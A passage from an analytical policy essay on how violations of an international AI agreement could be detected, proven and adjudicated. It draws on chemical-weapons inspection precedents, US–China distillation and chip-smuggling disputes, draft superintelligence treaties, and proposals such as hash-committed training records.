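Rented chips would make it harder to establish who broke an agreement. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. If a tenant broke the training limit in one of these data centres, the host government could say it had not known, and the tenant's government could say the work took place outside its territory.

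The accuser's best evidence would probably be an employee's account or an intercepted message, and publishing either could expose the source. The finished model does not help outsiders, because it is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The data centre's records could settle most of the argument, but the accused government controls them and could edit or delete them unless the agreement required built-in monitoring at the site. Meselson's team had a similar problem at Sverdlovsk, where outside evidence could not show what Compound 19 was for.

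### A declared model in a forbidden use

For the third case, suppose the agreement turns the Shenzhen understanding into a rule that a human must approve every attack. An army has declared a model it uses to plan supplies. During an offensive, the army's drones hit 600 targets in an hour, and the enemy claims the model chose and approved them by itself.

Unlike the other two cases, this one has victims and wreckage, but these look the same whether or not an officer approved the strikes. The pace of the strikes is a clue. If five officers shared the approvals, each had 30 seconds per target. With 6,000 targets, each would have had 3 seconds, hardly enough to look at a picture. But a badly written rule might count a hurried click as human involvement, and under Bessent's second wording the army could argue that no single strike was a "major" action.

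The army could answer with a computer log that showed an officer's name beside every target. Outsiders could not tell whether the army had written the log during the offensive or the week after. If the accuser had intercepted an order to switch off the approval step, it would face the usual choice between proving its case and protecting its source.

It might be obvious whose drones were used but unclear which AI model controlled them. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest keeping the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, inside a closely watched data centre. That cannot work once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

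The CWC's rule on tear gas also depends on how it is used, but a gas grenade in a trench is plainly not law enforcement. Many uses of AI have no visible setting that shows their purpose. A model that searches software for weaknesses does the same work for a defender as for an attacker, and the difference shows only when someone exploits a weakness.

### How the evidence would compare with a chemical attack

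After most of the chemical attacks in this history, investigators could at least establish what had happened, because the poison had left traces in bodies or buildings. A training run leaves no patients to examine or soil to sample, so investigators would struggle to establish what had happened, the task that OPCW teams have performed best.

Definitions in an AI agreement would also go out of date faster. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The CWC's ban covers new poisons because it does not depend on a list. Negotiators could likewise ban "dangerous" AI models, but members would then argue about what is dangerous, much as BWC members argue about what is peaceful. A limit on the number of computing operations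 is easier to check, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. I doubt any wording avoids both problems.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that AI violations are harder to judge because sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This contrast holds for sarin but not for chemical weapons in general. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and investigators could recognise it as a weapon at Douma because someone had dropped it on a block of flats. AI rules about building and training would apply before anyone had used the model, so they are closer to the BWC's ban on development than to the ban on chemical attacks.

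However, the most powerful AI systems need equipment that is much harder to hide than germs. Few companies make the chips, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Few countries have many of them, either. According to Just Security, an American law and policy website, a Federal Reserve analysis in October 2025 put the American share of the world's high-end computing power at about 74%. If China and a handful of others hold most of the rest, inspectors would have few suspects.

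This advantage may shrink if countries make their own chips, since Wasil and colleagues list domestic chip production among the ways to evade customs checks. China is building its own chip industry, although Bessent thinks it is "many years behind".

Investigators would also rarely have to cross a battlefield. If the data centre were in a quiet suburb, the government could not blame a delay on poor security, as Syria and Russia could at Douma. It could still refuse entry, as the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk.

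Governments could make outside observation more reliable by promising not to obstruct it. In the compliance provisions of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and sensors and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two states. An AI agreement with many members would therefore have no precedent for such a clause among the treaties they studied. Under such a clause, a government that pumped a building's waste heat into a lake to hide it from satellites would be in breach, whatever the building contained.

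| Accusation | Did it happen? | Did it break the rule? | Who did it? | Can the accuser show it? | Compared with a chemical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | Usually clear if inspectors get samples in time | Yes, if it was an attack | Often disputed | Samples yes, intelligence no | |
| Large undeclared data centre | Usually clear | Depends on the chips inside | The government in control of the site | Mostly, with commercial images | Easier |
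| Training run above the limit | Unclear from outside | Depends on how members count | Clear at a declared site, less so with rented chips | Rarely without exposing a source | Harder |
| Forbidden use of a declared model | The act may be visible, the model's part in it is not | Depends on what happened on a screen | The army may be known, the model often not | Rarely | Much harder |

The verdict on data centres holds only for large ones. A site with a few thousand chips might pass for an office building's server hall, and a government could have dozens of such sites. The verdict on training runs would change if a government broke the limit by a wide margin. If the highest estimate consistent with a country's electricity and chips were below the limit, outsiders could clear the country. But if the lowest estimate were above the limit, they would still have to show that the chips were training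 a model rather than serving customers.

### Accusations about copied models

Governments and companies already have disputes about AI that test these judgements, although they are over company terms and export laws rather than treaties. The most prominent dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one.

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious for a single customer, so the accusation depends on showing that the accounts were connected. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs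 of Claude distillation*, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

The American government soon adopted the accusation. In April, shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The next day, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers objected that he had not shown evidence.

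On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency published a much more detailed advisory. It named six Chinese companies, the American models each had allegedly copied, and the methods. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes resellers known as "transfer stations" that hid where requests came from. It also reports a claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

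The advisory was more cautious about the Chinese government's role, stating that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* likewise warns readers not to treat awareness as direction. Under an agreement between states, whether the government had directed the companies or only known what they were doing would determine whether the accuser had a case against China or only against six companies.

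China disputed the facts and also denied that there was a rule to break. Its foreign ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Its commerce ministry said that the charges had no legal basis, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States acted on the charges (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic itself calls widely used and legitimate. The Americans object to copying a competitor's model through fake accounts, which breaks the company's terms of service but no treaty.

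In July the same ministry had already made the reverse accusation, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. The statement began "It is understood that", which gives outsiders nothing to check.

One reply did offer a testable argument. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, wrote that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 15 July, so his colleagues would have had to copy, train and launch a leading model in 15 days. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes his joke that this would be a Guinness world record. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which makes the gap 36 days. Moonshot also did not need to build the whole model from Fable's answers, because a developer can add such material in the last stages of training. Xia's timeline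 shows that copying Fable cannot account for everything in K3, but it does not rule out some copying.

The networks of fake accounts very probably existed. The descriptions are specific, and OpenAI has reported similar behaviour on its own systems. Just Security quotes a disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers from American models and used third-party routers to get round OpenAI's restrictions. The three agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data, so their support counts for less than that of three independent sources. How much copying contributed to the Chinese models is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI industry as a whole.

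An accuser would rarely have evidence this good under an AI agreement. The alleged copying took place on American companies' computers, so the accusers held the records, whereas the accused would hold the records of a secret training run. Even in this case, outsiders cannot check the central claim, because Anthropic and OpenAI would expose their customers and detection methods if they published the full logs. The companies could let a few specialists from uninvolved countries examine a sample in confidence, as Germany could have done with the formula of Navalny's poison.

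### Accusations about smuggled chips

Evidence about chips has been stronger in some cases than in others, depending on what authorities could seize. In June 2025 Reuters reported that a senior American official, speaking anonymously, had accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round export controls and of having "large volumes" of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used less powerful chips that it had bought lawfully. Outsiders could not check either claim without seeing DeepSeek's servers.

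In December 2025, by contrast, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the man and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. American investigators could obtain shipping papers, follow payments and seize goods because much of the scheme ran through the United States. The pleas prove that smugglers were moving restricted chips in large numbers, but they don't show which Chinese laboratory, if any, trained a model on them.

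Such rules can also change quickly, as they did in this case. By November 2026 China could buy the H200 with a licence, and Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders". An investigator who found H200 chips in a Chinese data centre that month would have needed to know when each one arrived, and under what licence, before calling it evidence of a violation.

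## Rules for bringing and deciding a complaint under an AI agreement

The United States and China have argued about copied models and smuggled chips mostly through press statements, because no treaty gives them anywhere to take such a complaint. An AI agreement would need rules on who may complain, who investigates and who decides. Two published draft agreements contain some of these rules, and both come from people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans.

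*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an agency run by a 15-member council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would begin as a deal between the United States and China. No government has adopted either draft, and the first was written by people who admit that they do not know international law well.

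### What a complaint must contain

A government that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must identify the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken and the circumstances. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* also requires it to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, is stricter. A request under it must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations or technical information from a state's own sensors, so a defector's story would not be enough.

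The CWC's rule would suit AI better, because the best evidence of an illegal training run may well be an employee's account. The book's draft requires "credible information" before an inspection but doesn't define the term. It also requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Requiring accusers to present evidence favours governments with satellites and spies. An accuser could protect a source by showing the sensitive evidence to the agency's staff in confidence, but then the accused could not answer it. Secret evidence alone should therefore be enough to start an inspection but not to decide a case.

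The European Court of Human Rights also offers a model for dealing with recycled evidence. It rejects an application that is substantially the same as one it has already examined, unless the application contains relevant new information. Elected members of the Security Council raised a similar objection to Russia's dossier in 2022, but had no rule to cite.

A strict ban on recycled evidence would go too far. The wind records that helped explain the Sverdlovsk outbreak were 13 years old, so a new analysis of old data should count as new evidence. Evidence should count as recycled only if somebody has already tested it. Under that rule, Cuba could have brought its case about the thrips again.

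### Who can stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council can block a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. To do so, three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, must vote that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

*The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2006) calls this a "red light" formula. A member that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty chose the opposite rule, under which members must approve each inspection.

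| Agreement | Votes needed | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| CWC | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | Helps the inspection |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 to approve it, within 96 hours | Hurts the inspection |
| The book's draft | 8 of 15 to approve it | Hurts the inspection |
| MIRI's draft | Both the United States and China | Either can block it |

The choice of voting rule matters most when many governments abstain. In 2022 the Security Council voted on Russia's proposed inquiry, with two in favour, three against and ten abstentions. If the council in the book's draft split the same way, the request would fail because it would need eight votes in favour. Under a red-light rule it would go ahead, because opponents would need twelve votes to stop it and would have only three.

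A red-light rule therefore lets weak accusations through, including malicious ones. This is harmful because every inspection disrupts a site and exposes some of its secrets. But under this rule, Russia's charge would have gone to neutral inspectors rather than to a commission on which Russia sat, and Russia would have risked the inspectors reporting that they had found nothing.

The CWC deals with abuse of inspection requests mainly after the inspection. The Executive Council reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request one and, if so, considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. That payment would hardly matter to a rich government. Under the test-ban treaty, members could also suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the council, which would be a stronger penalty.

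A hostile majority could turn such penalties against an honest accuser. To prevent that, members could define abuse by how the accuser behaved, whether or not the charge proved correct. Hiding evidence that contradicts the charge would count as abuse. So would collecting signatures for a verdict before hearing the defence, as Russia did in 2022. Cuba was probably wrong about the thrips, but that alone would not justify penalising it.

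### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Mathews recalls in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that in 1992 some of those involved expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. No country has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so the rules against frivolous requests have never been used.

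*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) gives several reasons why a state might not request an inspection of a country it accuses. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding thousands of tonnes of chemical agent but never requested an inspection, and the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker suspected that it wanted to protect its sources. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. And if inspectors find nothing, a guilty state will seem innocent.

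Governments also disagree about when they may bring a complaint. China, Iran and Russia have argued that the accuser must first exhaust all consultations. The European Union points out that the negotiators softened "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". An AI agreement could settle this with one sentence saying whether consultations must come first.

Governments have gone as far as bombing a suspected site instead of requesting an inspection. In April 2018, after the attack on Douma, the United States and its allies fired 76 missiles at a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus, which they linked to chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had visited twice under a separate arrangement and reported nothing improper, although Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first visit. Greengarden argues that governments sure enough to bomb the site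 could easily have identified it in an inspection request.

Members have also found less confrontational options. The OPCW notes that they have asked for missions tailored to particular cases in Syria, Britain, Germany, Ukraine and elsewhere. These missions are probably the main reason members have not requested challenge inspections in recent years, since an invited team can supply laboratory results without anyone formally challenging another state.

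Tucker warned that the longer the procedure stays unused, the more politically charged the first request will be. An AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice inspections routine. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. The book's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, but only on suspicion. If the council approved requests too easily, an accused state's friends could use up that allowance on harmless sites.

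### Alarms that need no accuser

OPCW staff cannot open an investigation themselves when governments are reluctant to request one. In October 2025 the Director-General reminded members that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the treaty (OPCW 2025). In June 2026, researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden proposed an AI inspectorate that could open investigations without a government's request.

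Andersson Sundén and colleagues based the proposal on their study of 33 arms control treaties. Parties to two-sided treaties inspected each other 95% of the time and relied on an institution's inspectors 5% of the time. Treaties with many members relied on an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Those institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

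From this they derived a system with three layers. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked odd or a member asked. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

The researchers justify the trigger by arguing that challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron. The CWC's record only partly supports this, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection of a state without a patron either. But a trigger would help whatever makes governments reluctant to request inspections. It would also be a bigger step than the comparison with existing monitoring suggests. The test-ban treaty has a monitoring network of 337 facilities, but even if the treaty were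 in force, a government would still have to request an inspection.

The main practical problem is false alarms. Suppose a network checks 500 data centres every month, and 1% of the checks wrongly report a violation. That would produce about 60 false alarms a year from 6,000 checks. If two sites really break the rules and the network has a 90% chance of catching each, it will flag 1.8 real violations on average, so only about 3% of the alarms will be real.

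A second check, perhaps a confidential request for the site's records, could come before any visit. Suppose it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones.

| Stage | False alarms a year | Real violations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly check | 60 | 1.8 | 3% |
| After the second check | 3 | 1.6 | 35% |
| The same, if the monthly check's error rate were 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 52% |

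The inspectorate would make four or five visits a year, close to what people expected of the CWC in 1992. About two-thirds would be to innocent sites, so nobody should treat an alarm as an accusation, and staff should keep it confidential until the second check is over. The second check also lowers the chance of catching each violator from 90% to 81%, which leaves roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the two escapes.

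The false alarms would fall mostly on the countries with the most data centres. The United States had about 74% of high-end computing power in 2025. If sites were distributed the same way, about 44 of the 60 would be American, and the US government might well see that as harassment. A government that learned how the triggers worked could also keep its activity just below them.

The equipment for verifying an AI agreement is not ready yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

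### Inspectors and deadlines

An accused state should have little say over who inspects it. For a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Director-General picks the team, and nobody from the accusing or accused state may serve on it. In the book's draft, both states must approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of people approved in advance, but a government could still stall by rejecting names.

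Recruiting good inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people, although its members now let it rehire former inspectors.

The CWC's deadlines would be too long for an AI agreement. The accused gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country and may keep them out of the site for another 108 hours, about five days in all. Asada cites experts who think this is acceptable because traces of chemical weapons production are very hard to clean up, but a technician can delete a training log in seconds. A government may also have to wait 60 days before seeking a special session of all members, which is two-thirds of a 90-day training run.

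Both AI drafts give the accused five days to explain itself, half the time allowed under the CWC, and the book's draft also requires it to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours. Inspectors would enter a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. These measures would not stop someone inside from wiping a disk, so the duty to preserve records should begin before the accused learns of the complaint, ideally when it joins the agreement.

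A short deadline for inspections is useless if members don't prepare for them. By May 2025, 51 of the CWC's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies. An AI agreement could make a member's voting rights depend on completing such paperwork.

Negotiators should also be careful about copying the CWC's protections for secrets. A state under inspection may cover sensitive equipment, including computers, and log off its computer systems, though it must then make every reasonable effort to show that the equipment and systems are unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors at a chemical plant could still take samples from the pipes, but at a data centre most of the evidence would be on the covered computers.

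### Decisions that the loser cannot block

The CWC bars both disputants from voting on whether to stop an inspection, a decision that must be made within 12 hours. They may still take part in the review of the results, and the article on challenge inspections does not bar them from voting there. The book's draft does not bar disputants from voting at any stage, and its council has permanent seats for the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

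Barring the disputants from voting would not be enough. Without Russia and the United States, the Security Council vote of 2022 would have been one in favour, two against and ten abstentions, and the Council would still have decided nothing. The inspectors' findings need to take effect even if most governments abstain.

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because every member had to accept it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) then introduced reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Since the winner will almost never agree to that, adoption became practically automatic.

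The United States later found another way to block the system. Either side could appeal a ruling to the seven-member Appellate Body, which needed three members to hear a case. Governments still appointed its members by ordinary consensus, and from 2017 the United States refused to approve new members, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. By December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

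An AI agreement could let its inspectors' findings stand unless three-quarters of the uninvolved council members rejected them within, say, 30 days. This would give some protection against a bad report, while reverse consensus gives almost none. The agreement would also need to keep a minority from blocking appointments. The book's draft requires two-thirds of the council to choose a Director-General, so no single state has a veto, but six of the 15 members could leave the post empty. Letting the incumbent stay until members choose a successor would remove most of the incentive to block one.

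### Grading the findings and closing the case

Inspectors can often say something useful without being certain. The joint UN and OPCW investigators in Syria rated their evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient, and blamed someone only if the evidence was at least sufficient. The OPCW's later attribution team used a single standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, that team's first report was the first in which OPCW staff formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

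Inspectors should separately grade their confidence in whether the event happened, whether it broke the rule and who was responsible. They might be sure that a data centre exists, fairly confident that it trained a model above the limit, and unsure whether the government knew. A single grade would hide those differences. The drawback is that each side can quote the grade it likes, but readers can check such a quotation more easily than a vague sentence like the one that ended the yellow rain inquiry.

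A report that finds no violation should also state how likely the inspectors were to detect one if it existed. In the earlier calculation, a clean report from inspectors who catch 90% of violations lowered an observer's belief in a charge from 30% to about 4%. If the accused covered half the computers and the inspectors would catch only 50% of violations, that belief would fall only to about 18%. Publishing the probability of detection would make it harder for a guilty government to present a weak inspection as proof of innocence, one of the outcomes that has discouraged accusers.

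The last step is to close the case. Russia could keep raising its questions about Ukraine for years partly because the BWC has no rule for closing a complaint. In December 2015 the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, closed their inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. The agency had reported a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and no credible sign of such work after 2009.

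That case also shows the risk of closing a file. In 2018 Israel revealed that it had taken a secret archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and the IAEA soon began asking about sites Iran had never declared. The International Court of Justice has a sensible compromise. It will reopen a judgment only for a decisive fact that neither the court nor the state asking for revision knew at the time, provided the state's ignorance was not due to negligence. The state must apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment.

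An AI agreement could adopt the same test without the ten-year limit, since the best evidence against the Soviet Union and Syria emerged only after those governments fell. A case that nobody has been able to inspect should stay open, with a published list of what still needs checking.

### Would a great power accept a body it cannot block?

The strongest objection, which applies to nearly all these rules, is that the United States and China may refuse to join any body that can inspect them or rule against them without their consent. MIRI's draft allows for this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft's council would at first consist of those two countries and decide by unanimity. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. The draft calls the council a possible "neutral arbitrator", but it would have no neutral member in a dispute between its only two members.

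Mutual observation would partly make up for that. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every large training run on site, and each country would keep using its own intelligence. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked similarly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a commission that settled disputes under the first START treaty by consensus. But under New START, Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the commission could do nothing about it.

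The best evidence that major powers will accept a treaty without a veto is that the United States, Russia and China all joined the CWC, although none of them has a veto in its Executive Council. But the precedent is limited, because chemical weapons mattered less to their armed forces than AI does now, and nobody has tested their consent by requesting an inspection. In 1998, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no right of refusal. The test-ban treaty also has no veto on inspections, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

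An agreement can give great powers more than an ordinary vote but less than a full veto. The IAEA guarantees 13 of its board's 35 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the leading powers always have a seat but cannot block a decision alone. An AI agreement could also let great powers veto penalties but not inspections or the publication of findings. A guilty great power would then escape punishment, as Russia's vetoes often protected Syria, but other governments would at least have an independent account of what it did.

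Publication would matter a great deal if an agreement allowed members to use force. In the book's draft, a member with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. No one else has to confirm the evidence first, so a false accusation could legally justify an attack. MIRI's council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but the attacker could veto the conclusion. Requiring a government to request an inspection before it attacks would reduce the danger. If inspectors had to be given access within 24 hours, the government would rarely have a good reason not to wait.

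## Evidence that can withstand denial and forgery

In most of the weapons disputes, investigators had to collect evidence after the dispute began, often in a place that one side controlled. Members of an AI agreement could prepare much of the evidence before any dispute. The wind readings that helped explain the Sverdlovsk outbreak were convincing partly because an archive in Colorado had kept them for other reasons, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit an accusation. AI researchers have proposed ways to create similar records on purpose.

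### Counting declared chips

The simplest proposal is for each member to declare its data centres and let inspectors count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, with security cameras to show that the chips stay where they are. Inspectors would learn how many chips each site has, but not what the chips are doing.

A declaration is useful even if it is false, provided that somebody can check it, as OPCW inspectors did with Syria's chemical declaration.

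Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. That would reveal only a rough position and require no site visits, but the chips would need better protection against tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls to test methods that a later treaty might need. It rates video tours of data centres, in which a remote auditor directs the camera, as relatively established. Audits of the computing power that cloud companies rent out are newer.

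### A fingerprint lodged in advance

An operator can commit itself to a record of its work without showing the record to anyone. It runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

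Suppose a company trains a permitted model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. It could adapt the method in *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking AI training done by scientists. The company divides the training into one-hour segments. For each segment, it saves copies of the model from the start and end, along with a list of the data used. Every evening it combines the fingerprints of that day's files into a single fingerprint, such as 7c41e9 (real ones are much longer), and sends it to the agency that oversees the agreement. After 90 days the agency holds 90 short strings, which reveal nothing about the model.

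A year later, a rival government claims that the company invented part of its record to cover a forbidden project. The agency picks segments using a random number generated after the company lodged its fingerprints, so the company could not have known which segments would be checked. The company hands over the files for those segments, along with the other fingerprints from the same days. Staff at a secure facility then recalculate each day's fingerprint. If the lodged fingerprint was 7c41e9 and they get 7c41e9 again, the files are the ones the company had that evening, while a different result, such as b03d52, means somebody has changed them.

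A match does not show that the files are genuine, because the company could have made them up at the time. The staff therefore load the starting model, repeat the training on the listed data and compare the result with the end model in the record. Rounding causes small differences even when the files are genuine, but invented files produce larger ones.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
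|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

These odds depend on the share of false segments but barely on the size of the training run. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

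The checks take a lot of computation, though. Repeating 60 one-hour segments takes 6 million chip-hours, or 25 days at a facility with 10,000 chips. Using five-minute segments would cut that to about two days, but the company would have to save the model almost 26,000 times. If each copy takes up at least a terabyte, they would need at least about 26 petabytes of storage. The agreement would also have to treat missing files as a breach, because otherwise a guilty operator could say it had lost them.

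*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording every training step in compact fingerprints, because a full transcript would be far too long. Checkers can later compare a saved model with one kind of fingerprint geometrically. This helps because repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same numbers, and an ordinary fingerprint cannot show that two models are nearly the same.

Even a perfect record of one project does not show that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart propose adding up all the work that inspectors have verified and checking whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. In this example, the chips worked for 216 million chip-hours. If the verified records cover 95% of that, about 11 million chip-hours are unexplained. At 40% of top speed, the chips could have done about 1.6 × 10²⁵ training operations in that time, roughly a twentieth of the limit in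 the earlier case of a secret training run. These records could therefore clear the company in that case, which measurements of electricity use could not settle.

The method combines two practices that worked well in the chemical weapons cases. The lodged fingerprint serves as a chain of custody, and repeating the calculation is like sending part of a sample to a second laboratory, which nobody did with the yellow rain samples before Haig's announcement. The agency could also test its own staff by mixing invented records with the real ones, as the OPCW does with control samples.

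### Equipment that neither side has to trust

Governments would still need a facility that a company would trust with its secrets and whose results a rival government would believe. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, together with special monitoring hardware in the data centres under inspection. Neither side would want to rely on equipment the other had built alone.

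Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that partly avoids this problem. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, fingerprint the data going in and out, and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting side. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of that signal to check for leaked secrets. Inspectors could later ask for the original data behind any fingerprint and have the trusted facility examine it.

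The device does not exist yet, but its designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. It would work only if inspectors also checked the building for other connections. It would not stop a hidden project inside the building, but it would make the results hard to send out unnoticed. Someone else would still have to decide whether the recorded work was legal.

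Letting the operator watch the evidence leave would address complaints like the one Russia made when it asked for video of the sampling of Navalny's blood. A government that has seen the same signal as its accuser can less easily claim that somebody tampered with it.

None of this would help much with AI in weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today, and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Armies are unlikely to let a rival put monitoring equipment in their drones.

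### Inspectors and informants

People are the most available source of evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, which include destroying sample chips to examine them, are not yet practical.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three depend on equipment: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but they expect that cheats could get round the equipment until researchers have made substantial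 progress. Whistleblower programmes are ready now, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Several mediocre layers can make a good system. If each of the three layers that rely on people missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss one in eight. Six such layers would miss one in 64. But the failures would probably be related, since a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

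If informants' names were kept secret, outsiders would find their testimony hard to judge, as with the OPCW's witnesses from Douma. Committed records would partly solve this. An engineer could tell inspectors in confidence which week to look at, and they could include it among their random checks so that the operator could not be sure anyone had talked. If that week's files turned out to be false, the agency would have evidence that did not depend on the engineer's word.

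| Tool | What it could prove | Who could rely on it | What it would reveal | Readiness in 2026 | Closest practice in the weapons cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
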